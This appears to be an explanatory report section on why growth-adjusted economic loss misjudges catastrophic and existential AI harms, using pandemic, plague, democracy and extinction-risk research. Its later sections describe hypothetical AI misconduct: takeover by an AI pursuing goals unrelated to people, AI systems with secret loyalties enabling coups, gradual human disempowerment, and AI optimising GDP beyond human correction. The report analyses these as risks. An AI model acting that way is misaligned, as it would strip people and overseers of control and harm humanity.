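If mass death always cut output sharply, a separate price for lives might be unnecessary, because lost output would roughly indicate how many people died. We can test this against the 1918–20 influenza. In *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic*, Barro, Ursúa and Weng (2020) collected death rates for 48 countries with 92% of the world's population and estimated that the flu killed 40 million people, or 2.1% of humanity. This is a lower figure than Grey and Segerie give.

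They then compared the death rates with yearly growth in output per head from 1901 to 1929 in the 42 countries that had data. To separate the flu's effect from that of the First World War, they accounted for the share of each country's population that died in combat. For every 1% of the population that the flu killed, output per head fell by about 3%. At the world death rate of 2.1%, that implies a fall of 6%, though given the statistical uncertainty it could be anywhere from about 1% to 11.5%.

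Flu deaths and lost income went together, but a world total would have missed much of the harm. The flu killed a larger share of people in poor countries, which contributed least to world output. It killed 16.7 million people in India, which was 5.2% of the country's population and 42% of all flu deaths. The United States lost 0.5% of its population. Indian output shrank by 14.6% between 1916 and 1918, close to what the estimates predict from flu and war deaths combined. For the United States, they predict that the flu reduced output by only 1.5%.

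Policy Research in Macroeconomics, a think tank, objects that the GDP figures for Europe and North America don't support a 6% decline. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the 6% applies to a country with the world's average death rate. In Britain, where 0.46% of people died, the same estimate gives a fall of 1.4%.

Barro and colleagues couldn't establish whether the losses were permanent, and the harm's class depends on whether they were. In a country with the average death rate, output per head would be 6% lower and the population 2.1% smaller, so total output would be about 8% below the baseline. If that lasted five years, the loss would be above the 5% cut-off. If income per head recovered after one year, the five-year loss would be about 3%, which is in the range where the class is unclear. The world figure was probably lower in either case, because the richer countries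 had lower death rates.

### Wages and output after the Black Death

The Black Death is a harder test because it killed so many more people. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, a survey of the research by Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), puts European deaths at about 40% of the population, in line with an average over 274 places. The plague left fields, buildings and tools intact, so each survivor had more land and equipment to work with, which should raise income per head. But markets shrank and trade broke down, which should lower it.

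In the initial disruption, English output per head fell by 6% between 1348 and 1349, and real wages fell by about 20% over two years. In Spain, output per head fell by 3.3% and wages by 9%. In Florence, however, the real wages of unskilled workers rose by 87% between 1348 and 1350, while output per head in northern Italy fell by 1.5%.

Over the next half-century, wages and output per head rose in both England and northern Italy, although in England output per head rose much less than wages. Spanish output per head kept falling. Spain had been short of workers rather than land before the plague, so extra land was of little use to the survivors.

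Historians dispute how well off the survivors were. The wage records mostly describe craftsmen on large building sites and labourers on large farms, and don't include how many days people worked. English workers had more holidays after the plague, so their yearly earnings may have risen less than their daily pay. Jedwab and colleagues still conclude that ordinary people's living standards improved.

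The main lesson for a loss measure is to use total output rather than output per head. If 40% of people die and each survivor produces 25% more, output per head rises by 25% even though total output falls by 25%.

Total output still understates the deaths, because the survivors' gains offset part of the loss. Jedwab and colleagues cite a model by Weil and Wilde in which a poor country with half its present population would be 26% richer per head but produce 37% less in total. In the state of 10 million people, killing half the population would therefore reduce output by $3.7 billion a year, not $5 billion. The model leaves out the chaos that follows a disaster, so it describes the long run better than the first few years. Its result also depends on poor countries' reliance on land and natural resources, so a richer economy would gain less from having fewer people.

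### Giving poorer people more weight

One repair is to count a dollar for more when a poorer person loses it. An equity weight does this:

weight = (average world income ÷ victim's income)^*η*

Here *η*, as in the Ramsey rule, measures how quickly extra money loses its value as income rises. World output per head is about $13,900. With *η* = 1, a dollar lost in the destroyed state counts as $13.90, so its weighted loss of output is $139 billion. That is 0.125% of world output, the same as the state's share of the world's population. The two shares match because, when *η* is 1, losing a whole year's income counts the same for everyone. The weighted loss is therefore proportional to the number of people who lose their income.

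With *η* = 2, the weight is 194 and the loss is $1.9 trillion, or 1.7% of ordinary world output. A consistent analysis would weight everyone else's output too, which would lower the percentage.

The same method also applies to deaths. With *η* = 1, the local value of $118,000 per death becomes $1.6 million, and a death counts for that amount in any country. The state's 10 million deaths then come to about $16 trillion. Together with the weighted loss of output, that is about 3% of what the world produces in five years. Using one value for every country is similar to estimating the damage for each group and applying the average to everyone. The IPCC's *Working Group III* later described that approach as a special case of weighting by income.

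This also explains why the US price gave a figure as high as 18%. The table valued deaths as if every victim had an American income, but compared them with actual world output. If everyone's output were also counted at the American level, the world would produce $680 trillion a year, and the deaths would again come to about 3% over five years.

Equity weights therefore narrow the range a lot, but 3% is still between the two cut-offs, and setting *η* remains a moral choice, even at zero. An analyst who discounts future losses because later generations will be richer is already using a positive *η*, and has little excuse for dropping it when comparing rich and poor people alive today.

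Applying the weights requires knowing who bears the loss, and a national average hides poor people in rich countries. The weights are also designed for small losses, so they understate large ones. With *η* = 1, losing half of one's income at once should count as a 69% loss rather than 50%, and the loss should grow without limit as income approaches zero. The weighted figure for the destroyed state is therefore almost certainly too low.

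### Measuring the loss against the victims' own economy

A simpler fix is to divide the loss by what the victims' own economy would have produced. The destroyed state then has a loss of 100%, and the calculation doesn't require a price for a life or a value for *η*. India's contraction during the influenza years would also be easier to see than in a world average.

Any disaster is a total loss when measured over a small enough area. A town of 5,000 people may lose most of its output when its only factory closes, and a shop that burns down loses all of it. If a high local percentage loss were enough to make a harm catastrophic, the category would include every local ruin and be useless. Restricting the measure to nations doesn't solve this, because the smallest states have only about 10,000 people and a ruined province of 10 million people in a large country wouldn't qualify.

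A minimum population works better than a border. An analyst could require, for example, that at least a million people live in the area that has lost most of its output. This would exclude the town and the shop but keep the province and the destroyed state. The number is arbitrary, but readers can easily see it and dispute it. The analyst should also fix the area before calculating the loss. Otherwise, the analyst could draw a line around the worst-hit million people in almost any large recession and call the result a catastrophe.

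Even with these rules, a local measure misses harms that are spread thinly. If an AI-caused rise in food prices cost the poorest billion people 10% of their income, many people would go hungry, but any given region might not lose most of its output. Equity weights handle this case better.

### Counting the deaths separately

The last repair is to leave deaths out of the money total and report their number alongside it, so that the victims' incomes don't affect the count. The destroyed state's ten million deaths are well above the Delphi survey's threshold of one million, but far below the forecasters' threshold of 10% of humanity, since the state held about one person in 800. The harm's classification therefore still depends on the choice of threshold.

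Counting deaths also requires a baseline. For some countries, Barro and colleagues had no direct records of flu deaths, so they counted deaths during the pandemic above the average rate for the three years before and after it. Two events with the same death count can also differ in years of life lost. The 1918 influenza killed unusually many young adults, who lost more years of life than the elderly victims of an ordinary flu.

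A count of deaths also misses people who survive but lose nearly everything. Suppose all 10 million people escape before the disaster and find work abroad that pays $5,000 a year. Nobody dies, and world output rises by $40 billion, so the destruction of their country counts as a gain. Only the loss relative to their own former economy, which is still 100%, indicates that something terrible has happened.

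## Checking harms that cannot be undone

The ten million refugees in the last example might one day go back and rebuild their country, or the disaster might have made the land permanently uninhabitable. Their loss in the first year is 100% either way. A harm to all of humanity is catastrophic if people can rebuild and existential if they can't.

### Depth, duration and recovery

A loss figure combines how far output falls below the baseline, how many years it stays there, and whether people could ever close the gap. A deep but temporary loss can therefore produce the same figure as a shallower, permanent one. With 3% growth and a 6% discount rate, losing half of all output for ten years and losing an eighth of it forever both amount to about 4.3 years of output.

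Growth-adjusted loss doesn't account for whether a society can recover. Suppose two worlds each spend 50 years with output 40% below the baseline. If the discount rate equals the growth rate, each loses 20 years of baseline output. In one world, a war has wrecked the factories, but the survivors still have libraries, engineers and working governments, and they eventually return to the baseline. In the other, a regime with an automated police force holds output down, and nobody will ever be able to remove it. After 50 years, the two worlds have identical national accounts. Summing the losses over all future years would distinguish them, but only if the analyst already knew which world would recover.

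*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, argues that two catastrophes with comparable losses can lead to very different futures if people keep the knowledge, coordination and capacity to rebuild after one but not the other. A collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable.

Permanence is not enough by itself, as the earlier example of a permanent 10% loss showed. An existential harm also has to be drastic.

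### Extinction as a loss of output

The formula for a permanent loss, *x* ÷ (*r* − *g*), also applies to extinction, with *x* at 100%. The approximate costs, in years of output, are:

| Discount rate minus growth rate | Extinction | Permanent halving | Permanent 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 3 points | 33 | 17 | 3.3 |
| 5 points | 20 | 10 | 2 |

All the figures for extinction are well above Apollo's price of about five years of output, but the discount rate alone changes them by a factor of five. With 3% growth and a 6% discount rate, about three-quarters of the calculated cost comes from output lost in the next 50 years. At those rates, extinction 50 years from now would cost only about 8 years of output, the same as permanently losing 24% of output starting today.

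In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), Andrew Leigh, the minister quoted at the start, objects to this use of discounting. He thinks rates of 3 to 5% make sense for comparing incomes but not for comparing lives. At 5% a year, one person alive today would outweigh 8 billion people living 500 years from now, which few people would accept.

### Extinction and a permanent halving

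At any discount rate for which the formula works, the loss from extinction is exactly twice the loss from a permanent halving of output. That ratio makes sense if output halves because there are half as many people, each as well off as before, and if the value of a future is the total wellbeing of everyone who lives in it.

If everyone survives on half the income, the ratio looks much too low. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) values a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, six times average yearly consumption. If *η*, the rate at which extra money loses its value, is 1, halving everyone's consumption removes about 12% of the value of being alive. Extinction removes all of it, so it is almost nine times as bad. With *η* = 2, the halving removes 17%, and extinction is six times as bad. These ratios are based on Jones's figures for Americans. People close to subsistence would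 lose much more from a halving, and many would die.

Some philosophers deny that extinction is much worse than other disasters. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is then terrible for the people who die, but it does not harm the people who would otherwise have been born. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds two reasons for doubt. Some people give preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness, and some believe that other animals would be better off without humans. She expects even these people would regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. For them, a harm that leaves most people alive could be worse than extinction.

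### Defining existential catastrophe by lost value

Greaves compares several definitions of existential catastrophe. The narrowest covers only the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. The word "premature" is needed because humanity will eventually die out anyway, and "intelligent, sentient life" includes any successors to *Homo sapiens*. But this definition excludes outcomes that might be nearly as bad. Her examples are a war after which the survivors live at subsistence level and never regain advanced technology, a worldwide regime that permanently keeps most people in misery, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

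She therefore prefers to use extinction as a benchmark and ask how much of the value of humanity's future an event removes. Let *E* be the expected value of the future before the event, *F* the expected value given the event, and *X* the value if humanity died out immediately and painlessly. The event is an existential catastrophe if

(*E* − *F*) ÷ (*E* − *X*) > *α*

where *α* is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but considers 50% reasonable too. Growth-adjusted loss has the same form, so the two measures differ mainly in what they count.

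That difference can change a harm's class. Growth-adjusted loss is 50% whether half of humanity dies and the population never recovers, or everyone survives on half the income. Adding up everyone's wellbeing instead gives a loss of about 50% in the first case, which is at the lower of her two thresholds. In the second case it gives 12 to 17% on the figures above, far below both thresholds.

Greaves uses expected value because nobody can be certain that a harm is permanent. In one of her examples, a dictatorship takes over the world, and people have a 1% chance of overthrowing it before humanity dies out. Suppose life under the dictatorship is worth no more than extinction, and overthrowing it would restore all the lost value. The takeover then removes 99% of the expected value, so it is existential at either threshold. If the chance of overthrow were 60%, the loss would be 40%, and the same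 takeover would not be existential.

The best-known definitions, including Ord's, refer to humanity's "potential" instead. If potential means the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape has destroyed none of it. If it means what humanity could achieve by acting as well as possible, the definition excludes many of the disasters people worry about, because they happen when humanity acts badly. Greaves concludes that the most useful meaning of potential is expected value.

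Expected value also helps to identify when a harm occurred. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made itself impossible to remove, and people discover this ten years later. The discovery might cause panic and a fall in output, but the catastrophe happened at the takeover. To get this result, Greaves has to calculate only what the discovery would cause. If she updated the probabilities based on what people learned, the discovery itself would count as the catastrophe.

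Permanence is an optional condition in her scheme. She imagines a sadist who creates an enormous number of people in this century, tortures them all, and then dies, and life returns to normal. With enough victims, this could remove as much value as extinction, although the harm wouldn't last. She calls the case unrealistic and sees some merit in requiring permanence, which would exclude it.

Greaves does not claim that her argument is conclusive, and the formula works only if premature extinction is enormously bad. National accounts also don't record expected value. But her definition has a clear advantage over lost output, which can be small or even negative when the loss of value is enormous.

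### A takeover in which output rises

Output measures production, which could continue without people. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model what might happen after the arrival of transformative AI, which they define as AI that allows machines to do every economically valuable task better than humans. In their simplest disaster scenario, such an AI takes control and devotes energy and materials to a goal unrelated to people. Everyone dies because nothing sustains them, but the machines keep producing. In the model, growth after a takeover depends on how fast computing power and robots accumulate, which has historically been about 20 to 30% a year.

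Suppose the takeover halves output and the machines then expand it by 20% a year, while the baseline grows by 3%. The loss over the first five years is 18%, about twice that of the Great Depression. Output overtakes the baseline during the fifth year, and the loss over ten years is −32%, which counts as an economic gain even though everyone has died.

If an AI takeover itself destroyed nothing, the growth-adjusted loss would be about zero, even if the baseline is the same AI without the harm. This is because, in the model, an AI that serves people and one that ignores them can run the same machines and produce the same amount.

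Such an economy might have no GDP at all, because GDP measures market value and a single AI that controlled everything would not need markets. The loss would then be undefined, which is no more useful than a negative number.

The sign can also be wrong when people survive. Suppose output grows by 20% a year for ten years, to about six times its starting level, while the share that people consume falls from 60% to 5%. Human consumption then falls by almost half. Growiec and Prettner cite a scenario by Critch and Russell in which companies run entirely by machines trade with one another and gradually stop serving human needs. If one of these companies built a new factory for another, the sale would still add to GDP.

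### Counting human consumption instead

An obvious reply is to measure what people consume instead of what the economy produces, which would capture both extinction and mass poverty. If everyone dies, consumption falls to zero and the loss is 100%, even if machines keep producing. In the second example, people consume 62% less after ten years than they would have if their old share had grown by 3% a year.

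Growth-adjusted economic loss fails as a measure if people lose control but remain comfortable. Suppose an AI system that nobody can overrule raises human consumption by 5% a year, compared with 3% in the baseline. After 20 years, people consume 47% more than they otherwise would have. They may also be healthy and safe, but neither they nor their descendants can decide what kind of society they live in.

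*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts an outcome as existential if people have permanently lost both meaningful influence over civilisation and any realistic way to regain it. Handing even many decisions to machines is not enough by itself, because people can still be able to replace the system or change its goals. People might also lose their influence gradually through institutions, without a takeover.

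Someone who cares only about wellbeing might object that comfortable people have lost little of value. In Greaves's example of a totalitarian regime, most people have very low wellbeing, and her definition would not automatically cover a benevolent one. Her approach allows for other kinds of value, such as self-government, but someone has to decide how much they count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that this is partly a moral judgement.

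Lack of control is also a practical worry for people who live comfortably, because their comfort depends on the system continuing to treat them well, and they cannot correct it if it stops. Consumption figures would show the danger only after their lives had got worse.

### Survival as a separate term

When economists model human extinction, they usually keep survival separate from output. Leigh describes the standard approach as adding up wellbeing over time, with three factors for each year:

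welfare in a year = discount factor × wellbeing from consumption × survival

Survival is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. A depression lowers consumption for a while but leaves survival at 1. Extinction sets survival to 0 in every later year, so no amount of machine production in those years can raise the total.

Leigh thinks economists have neglected extinction because their usual tools suit small changes, priced risks and outcomes within a familiar range. Economists are less comfortable with tiny probabilities of enormous losses, especially when they don't know the probabilities. He would still keep cost–benefit analysis, because without it there would be no disciplined way to account for the size of the loss. He also says that a collapse that permanently rules out recovery could be grouped with extinction. But his survival term stays at 1 as long as humanity exists, so including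 such a collapse would require a different definition of survival.

*The A.I. Dilemma*, an earlier paper than Jones's one on safety spending, uses this separation to compare growth with the risk of extinction. In Jones's first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He calls the risk figures "completely made up". The best policy is to keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals growth divided by risk, or 10 ÷ 1 = 10. That value starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

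How long people would use the AI depends on *η*. With *η* = 1, they would use it for 40 years, until consumption had risen 55-fold, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. With *η* = 2, they would stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2%, the target would be 5, below today's value, so they should never start.

His second model has a single risk of extinction when people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Apart from mortality, the discount rate net of births is 1%. The table gives the highest risk worth taking:

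| *η* | For 10% growth | For unlimited consumption at once | For 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The figures for *η* = 2 are low because wellbeing has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, a year of life today is worth 6, and unlimited wealth could raise that only to 7. Ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the same gain. Longer lives are worth a larger gamble because this ceiling doesn't limit their value.

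If AI multiplied output by 55, comparing expected output would instead favor taking the gamble, even with a 98% chance that everyone died.

Jones's model does not distinguish the certain death of 10% of people from a 10% chance of extinction, because each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people would judge the two differently. This is a serious limitation for sorting harms, since the first is a catastrophe humanity could recover from and the second is a chance of an existential one.

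Growiec and Prettner extend the approach to dangers that appear after a takeover. Their "p(doom)", the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, depends on whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes over, whether its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start and, if they do not, whether people will be unable to correct them later. If each of these four has a 50% chance, p(doom) is about 19%. They offer such numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

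They then calculate how much danger a planner acting for humanity should accept. In their main case, growth is 30% a year after a takeover and 1.75% without one, the discount rate is 3%, and *η* = 1.5. The planner should accept an immediate risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. If extinction were certain to follow eventually, the planner should go ahead only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the danger rose with consumption without limit, the planner should never go ahead.

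These results are very sensitive to *η*. The acceptable immediate risk falls from 45% with *η* = 1 to about 0.001% with *η* = 2. Even with *η* = 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

The results also depend on how well off people are at the start. The model measures consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, and the published thresholds imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. This figure appears to be American consumption in dollars, with subsistence set at $1 a year. At that level, when *η* = 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones, so further growth can add almost nothing to welfare. Using Jones's figure with everything else unchanged raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Treating survival separately still makes sense, but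 the 0.28% is much less certain than it looks.

Neither model settles how to value a future in which people live comfortably but have no control. Growiec and Prettner include permanent disempowerment in p(doom), but in their calculations they assign doom a value of zero, as if everyone had died.

### Normal growth before a collapse

A separate survival term records extinction correctly once it happens. Predicting extinction is harder because output may grow normally, or unusually fast, until the last year. Growiec and Prettner describe four ways this could happen.

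An AI might have a goal that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water or breathable air. As long as the AI has to provide that necessity in order to produce what it values, everyone lives well. When it discovers a technology that removes this requirement, people die. Another AI might have a goal so broad that it includes something lethal, such as a new addictive drug or a microbe that is useful for making energy. An AI that had run the economy well for decades might also stop working after people had lost the ability to operate its machines.

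In the remaining case, the danger builds up as a side effect of growth, for instance through pollution or the spread of weapons. In one version of the model, the yearly risk of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption, for example by 0.1 percentage points for each 2.7-fold increase. At that rate, and with the paper's simplifying assumption that people start at subsistence level, humanity would survive an average of 177 years if consumption grew by 5% a year, but only 72 if it grew by 30%. Faster growth would make the loss look smaller, or more negative, while bringing extinction closer.

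An analyst who measured growth-adjusted loss every year would report no harm in any of these worlds until it was too late. Ten years of zero losses do not show that the eleventh year will be safe. Analysts therefore need to estimate the risk of collapse separately, using factors such as what the AI controls, whether people can still correct it, and whether they could live without it.

### Evidence that a harm is permanent

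*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that, once a harm has occurred, judging whether people can recover requires separate evidence. Neither a large loss nor a failure to recover by a particular date shows that the harm is permanent. The analyst has to explain why recovery would remain impossible. After a collapse, this means checking whether enough people, knowledge and organisation survive to rebuild a viable civilisation, even one quite unlike today's. After a loss of control, it means checking whether people can still challenge decisions, replace the systems that make them, or change the rules.

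The paper also divides existential risk according to whether a civilisation-scale catastrophe comes first. It estimates no probabilities, but suppose for illustration that there is a 10% chance of such a catastrophe and a 5% chance that humanity would fail to recover from it. The existential risk by this route is 0.5%. If there is also a 1% chance that people permanently lose control without any catastrophe, the total is 1.5%, and two-thirds of it comes from cases that might never produce a large economic loss. Checking only the harms with the largest losses for permanence is therefore not enough.

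Demanding proof of permanence would be too strict. Nobody living under a dictatorship can prove that it will never fall, so a harm that left people alive could never qualify as existential. Greaves's use of expected value gives a workable standard. With a threshold of 50%, a regime as bad as extinction would qualify as existential if the chance of ever removing it and regaining everything it had taken was below one half. An analyst can state that chance and the reasons for it next to the loss figure, so that readers who disagree with the estimate can see how the classification would change.

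## Checking harms aimed at institutions

Institutional harm is damage to the bodies and rules by which a society governs itself, such as its elections, courts or statistical office. A permanent dictatorship would probably begin with smaller damage of this kind. Output is a poor measure of even severe institutional harm. It responds slowly, since factories keep running after a rigged election. Economists dispute the size of the effect, because countries seldom change how they govern themselves without much else changing at the same time. And the damaged body may be the one that measures output, in which case nobody can trust the figures used to calculate the loss.

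Most of the evidence concerns elections. Economists can compare a country's output before and after the year it began or stopped holding free elections. The cost of damaged public knowledge is much harder to estimate, because nobody can date when a public lost the ability to tell true reports from false ones.

### What democracy adds to output

In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) argue that democracy increases economic growth, using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They counted a country as democratic only when several published indices agreed, which gave them 122 changes to democracy and 71 reversals. Many economists had previously thought that democracy did not increase growth. Robert Barro wrote in 1997 that political rights had no effect on it, and a 2005 review by Gerring and colleagues concluded that democracy's net effect over five decades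 was negative or null.

The main difficulty is that dictatorships tend to fall during recessions. A new democracy therefore starts out poor, and a simple comparison blames it for a slump it inherited. To deal with this, Acemoglu and colleagues used a model that accounts for each country's recent output:

*y*ₜ = *βD*ₜ + *γ*₁*y*ₜ₋₁ + *γ*₂*y*ₜ₋₂ + *γ*₃*y*ₜ₋₃ + *γ*₄*y*ₜ₋₄ + country effect + year effect + error

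Here *y* is the logarithm of output per head, and *D* is 1 in a democracy and 0 otherwise. The country effect controls for lasting differences between countries, such as geography, and the year effect controls for worldwide booms and slumps. The four earlier values of *y* control for the dip in output per head before the change of regime.

Each year's output depends on output in earlier years, so the effect of a small *β* accumulates. A permanent transition to democracy eventually raises output per head by *β* ÷ (1 − *γ*₁ − *γ*₂ − *γ*₃ − *γ*₄). In the working-paper version, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2014) estimated *β* at about 0.8% and the long-run gain at 21%, which implies that the four *γ* values add up to about 0.96.

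Acemoglu and colleagues checked the result in two other ways. First, they compared countries that became democratic with countries that did not but had been about as likely to, judging by their recent output. In the published version, this gave a gain of 20 to 25%. Second, they used the fact that dictatorships often fall in regional waves, as in Eastern Europe after the collapse of the Soviet Union. They predicted each country's regime from those of similar countries in its region, and found a gain of about 25% after 25 years. This second check is valid only if regime changes elsewhere in the region affect a country's output solely through its own politics. Regional trade or unrest could violate that condition, but controlling for them made little difference.

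The main estimate is that output per head is about 20% higher 25 years after a country becomes democratic. But in MIT News' *Study: Democracy fosters economic growth*, Acemoglu says new democracies are not noticeably richer than other countries after five or six years, and only a little richer after 10 to 15.

The size of the gain is still in dispute. In *Democracy does cause growth: Comment* (2019), Eberhardt found that the long-run effect fell sharply and lost statistical significance when he left out a fraction of the observations. Acemoglu and colleagues had removed outliers in 2014 with little change, so the result seems to depend on which observations are dropped. Eberhardt blamed two assumptions: that democracy has the same long-run effect everywhere, and that common shocks affect all countries equally. His *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness* (2022) let the effect differ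 between countries and found an average gain of 10%.

Other estimates suggest that the gain from becoming democratic depends on how strong a country's rule of law already is. Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group, reports figures from the Atlantic Council's 2025 index of freedom and prosperity. On average, becoming democratic raised output per head over 20 years by 12.3% in countries where the rule of law was weak and by 5.3% where it was strong.

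### A coup in a large economy

Suppose a small group uses AI to seize power in a country that produces a quarter of world output, which is close to the American share. Suppose also that losing democracy lowers a country's output by the same factor that gaining it would have raised it, which is 1.20 after 25 years. The country's output would then be 1 ÷ 1.20, or 83%, of what it would otherwise have been. That is a loss of a sixth of its own output and about 4% of the world's.

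Reversing the estimate in this way is an assumption. In their 2014 version, Acemoglu and colleagues found that reversals reduced output in the main model, but their comparison with similar countries worked poorly for reversals. They concluded that the sample contained too little information to estimate the effect precisely. No country with a quarter of world output lost its democracy during those 50 years. The democracies in the data include Bangladesh, Kyrgyzstan and Nepal, which struggled with corruption and weak government while democratic, so they may be a poor guide to what a rich country would lose.

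The next table applies the same assumption to each estimate.

| Estimated gain from democracy | Loss of the country's own output | Loss of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% after 25 years (Acemoglu and colleagues) | 16.7% | 4.2% |
| 12.3% after 20 years (weak rule of law) | 11.0% | 2.7% |
| 10% in the long run (Eberhardt) | 9.1% | 2.3% |
| 5.3% after 20 years (strong rule of law) | 5.0% | 1.3% |
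| None (the older view) | 0% | 0% |

None of these losses reaches the 5% cut-off for a catastrophic harm. The bottom two rows may be the most relevant for a rich country with strong courts, although a coup that also destroyed the courts would presumably cause a larger loss.

The table also shows the loss at its largest, but the cut-offs apply to losses over five years. In 2014, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the average gain over the first five years of democracy at 1.4 to 2.1%. If the coup reversed that gain, the loss would be at most about 0.5% of world output. That would make the coup severe at most, level with Lloyd's scenario of an attack on a payment system.

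Over a longer horizon, this loss ranks above the three-year slump compared earlier, but its class does not change. If the loss builds up in a straight line over 25 years and then stays at 4.2%, with the discount rate equal to the growth rate, it adds up to about 1.6 years of world output over 50 years, compared with 0.45 years for the slump. That 1.6 years is still only 3.2% of what the world would produce in half a century.

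Even the end of democracy in dozens of countries would barely reach the threshold on this measure. The share of countries that were democratic rose from 31.5% in 1960 to 64.1% in 2010. Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* quotes an estimate by Acemoglu and his co-authors that this spread raised world output by roughly 6%. Undoing all of it would cost about 5.7% of world output, and only after decades. The worst pandemic scenario modelled by Lloyd's causes a similar loss, but few people who value self-government would accept that losing 50 years of democratic progress is about as bad as that pandemic.

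### When a captured state reports its own output

These losses would appear in the data only if somebody measured output honestly. A government that has taken control of its statistical office can publish whatever figures it likes. Economists have found a way to estimate how much such governments exaggerate.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official output with satellite records of night-time light. Places usually get brighter as their economies grow, and governments can't easily fake the light. If all governments reported honestly and light followed output in the same way everywhere, a given increase in light would go with the same increase in reported output under any regime. Martinez found that reported output rose more in autocracies than in democracies for the same increase in light. He estimates that autocracies overstate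 yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%.

The gap remained when Martinez took into account many differences that could affect how autocracies use light, including economic structure, urbanisation and electrification. An early draft, Martinez (2017), *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, also found a larger gap in years of low growth and before elections, when governments have more reason to exaggerate. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A*, Martinez adds that the inflation is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which outsiders can't check. Different lighting habits would not explain why governments inflate these figures but avoid inflating foreign trade, which other countries also record.

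Elections don't fully prevent governments from exaggerating growth. Chan and co-authors applied the same idea to democracies and found that overstated growth preceded gains in the government's popularity. An overstatement of about 1% was associated with a 0.5% rise in the share of voters who intended to support the incumbent.

Exaggeration on the scale Martinez estimates would hide the economic loss from the coup. Suppose the country would have grown by 3% a year as a democracy, but the coup leaves its output a sixth lower than that after 25 years. Its actual growth is then about 2.25% a year. If the new government overstates this growth rate by 35%, it reports 3.04%. After 25 years, official output is about 1% above the baseline, so the growth-adjusted loss calculated from it is slightly negative.

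The same bias may also have lowered the estimates of democracy's value, which rely largely on official figures. If a dictatorship reports annual growth of 2% but actually grows by about 1.5%, its actual output after 25 years is 12% lower than it claims. Correcting for this would raise the estimated gain from democracy from 20% to about 36%, and the loss from the coup to 6.7% of world output, above the 5% cut-off. The correction assumes that democracies report honestly and that every dictatorship exaggerates by the average amount. Still, the class of an institutional harm can depend on an adjustment that few analysts would think to make.

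The officials who collect the data can also be in danger. In an extreme case described in the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of Martinez's study, the Soviet state executed the civil servants in charge of the 1937 census after they reported results that the leadership found unsatisfactory. That census measured population, not output. It is still relevant because counting deaths separately was one of the repairs to the measure for harms that fall on poor people, and a state that can suppress a census can also hide deaths.

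Analysts can partly replace a captured statistics office's figures with satellite images and other countries' trade records. These substitutes may work less well for an economy in which AI produces much of the output, since a data centre can double its useful computation without giving off any more light at night for satellites to detect.

### Control without a fall in output

In the coup example, the loss of output was small or hidden. Several writers describe how AI could damage institutions without causing any economic loss.

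*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that seizing a country has always required many helpers. Soldiers or officials can stop a coup by refusing to obey orders or turn up for work. If AI systems could do those jobs, a leader would no longer need the helpers' consent. The paper focuses on AI systems loyal to one person, AI systems with undetected secret loyalties, and small groups with sole access to the most capable models. Such a coup could be quick and nearly bloodless. Earlier plotters had to worry about strikes, but the AI systems that made this coup possible could also keep the economy running.

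*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over institutions without a coup. In its account, economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less power to make them. No single decision marks the loss, and each step may look like an ordinary gain in efficiency.

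Growth can itself drive this process. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that competition pushes control towards machines, because groups that refuse to hand decisions to AI will lose out to groups that don't. He also suspects that AI will be better at pursuing easily measured targets, such as GDP, than the wellbeing that people care about. His example is a heavily polluting industrial policy that raises output without making anyone better off.

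This is a worse problem for growth-adjusted loss than ordinary measurement error. If AI systems run a country's policy with the goal of raising GDP, their work will itself make the loss figure look good. Unlike the extreme case of a takeover with rising output, in which everyone was dead, this case leaves people alive and involves no intent to harm.

Bales suggests that people might be unable to reverse the change because powerful people may benefit from the system, a group that stopped using AI would fall behind its competitors, and others may have lost the skills to identify what went wrong. He thinks that if this lasted, it could be an existential catastrophe, either because most people's lives were barely tolerable or because humanity had missed a much better future. He describes these paths as speculative. Governments already pursue GDP growth without having destroyed their citizens'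 future, so the argument depends on AI pursuing it more single-mindedly and with less human correction.

### Many harms below the cut-off

So far, each example has been a single event or trend. Harms that look minor one by one can also do great damage together.

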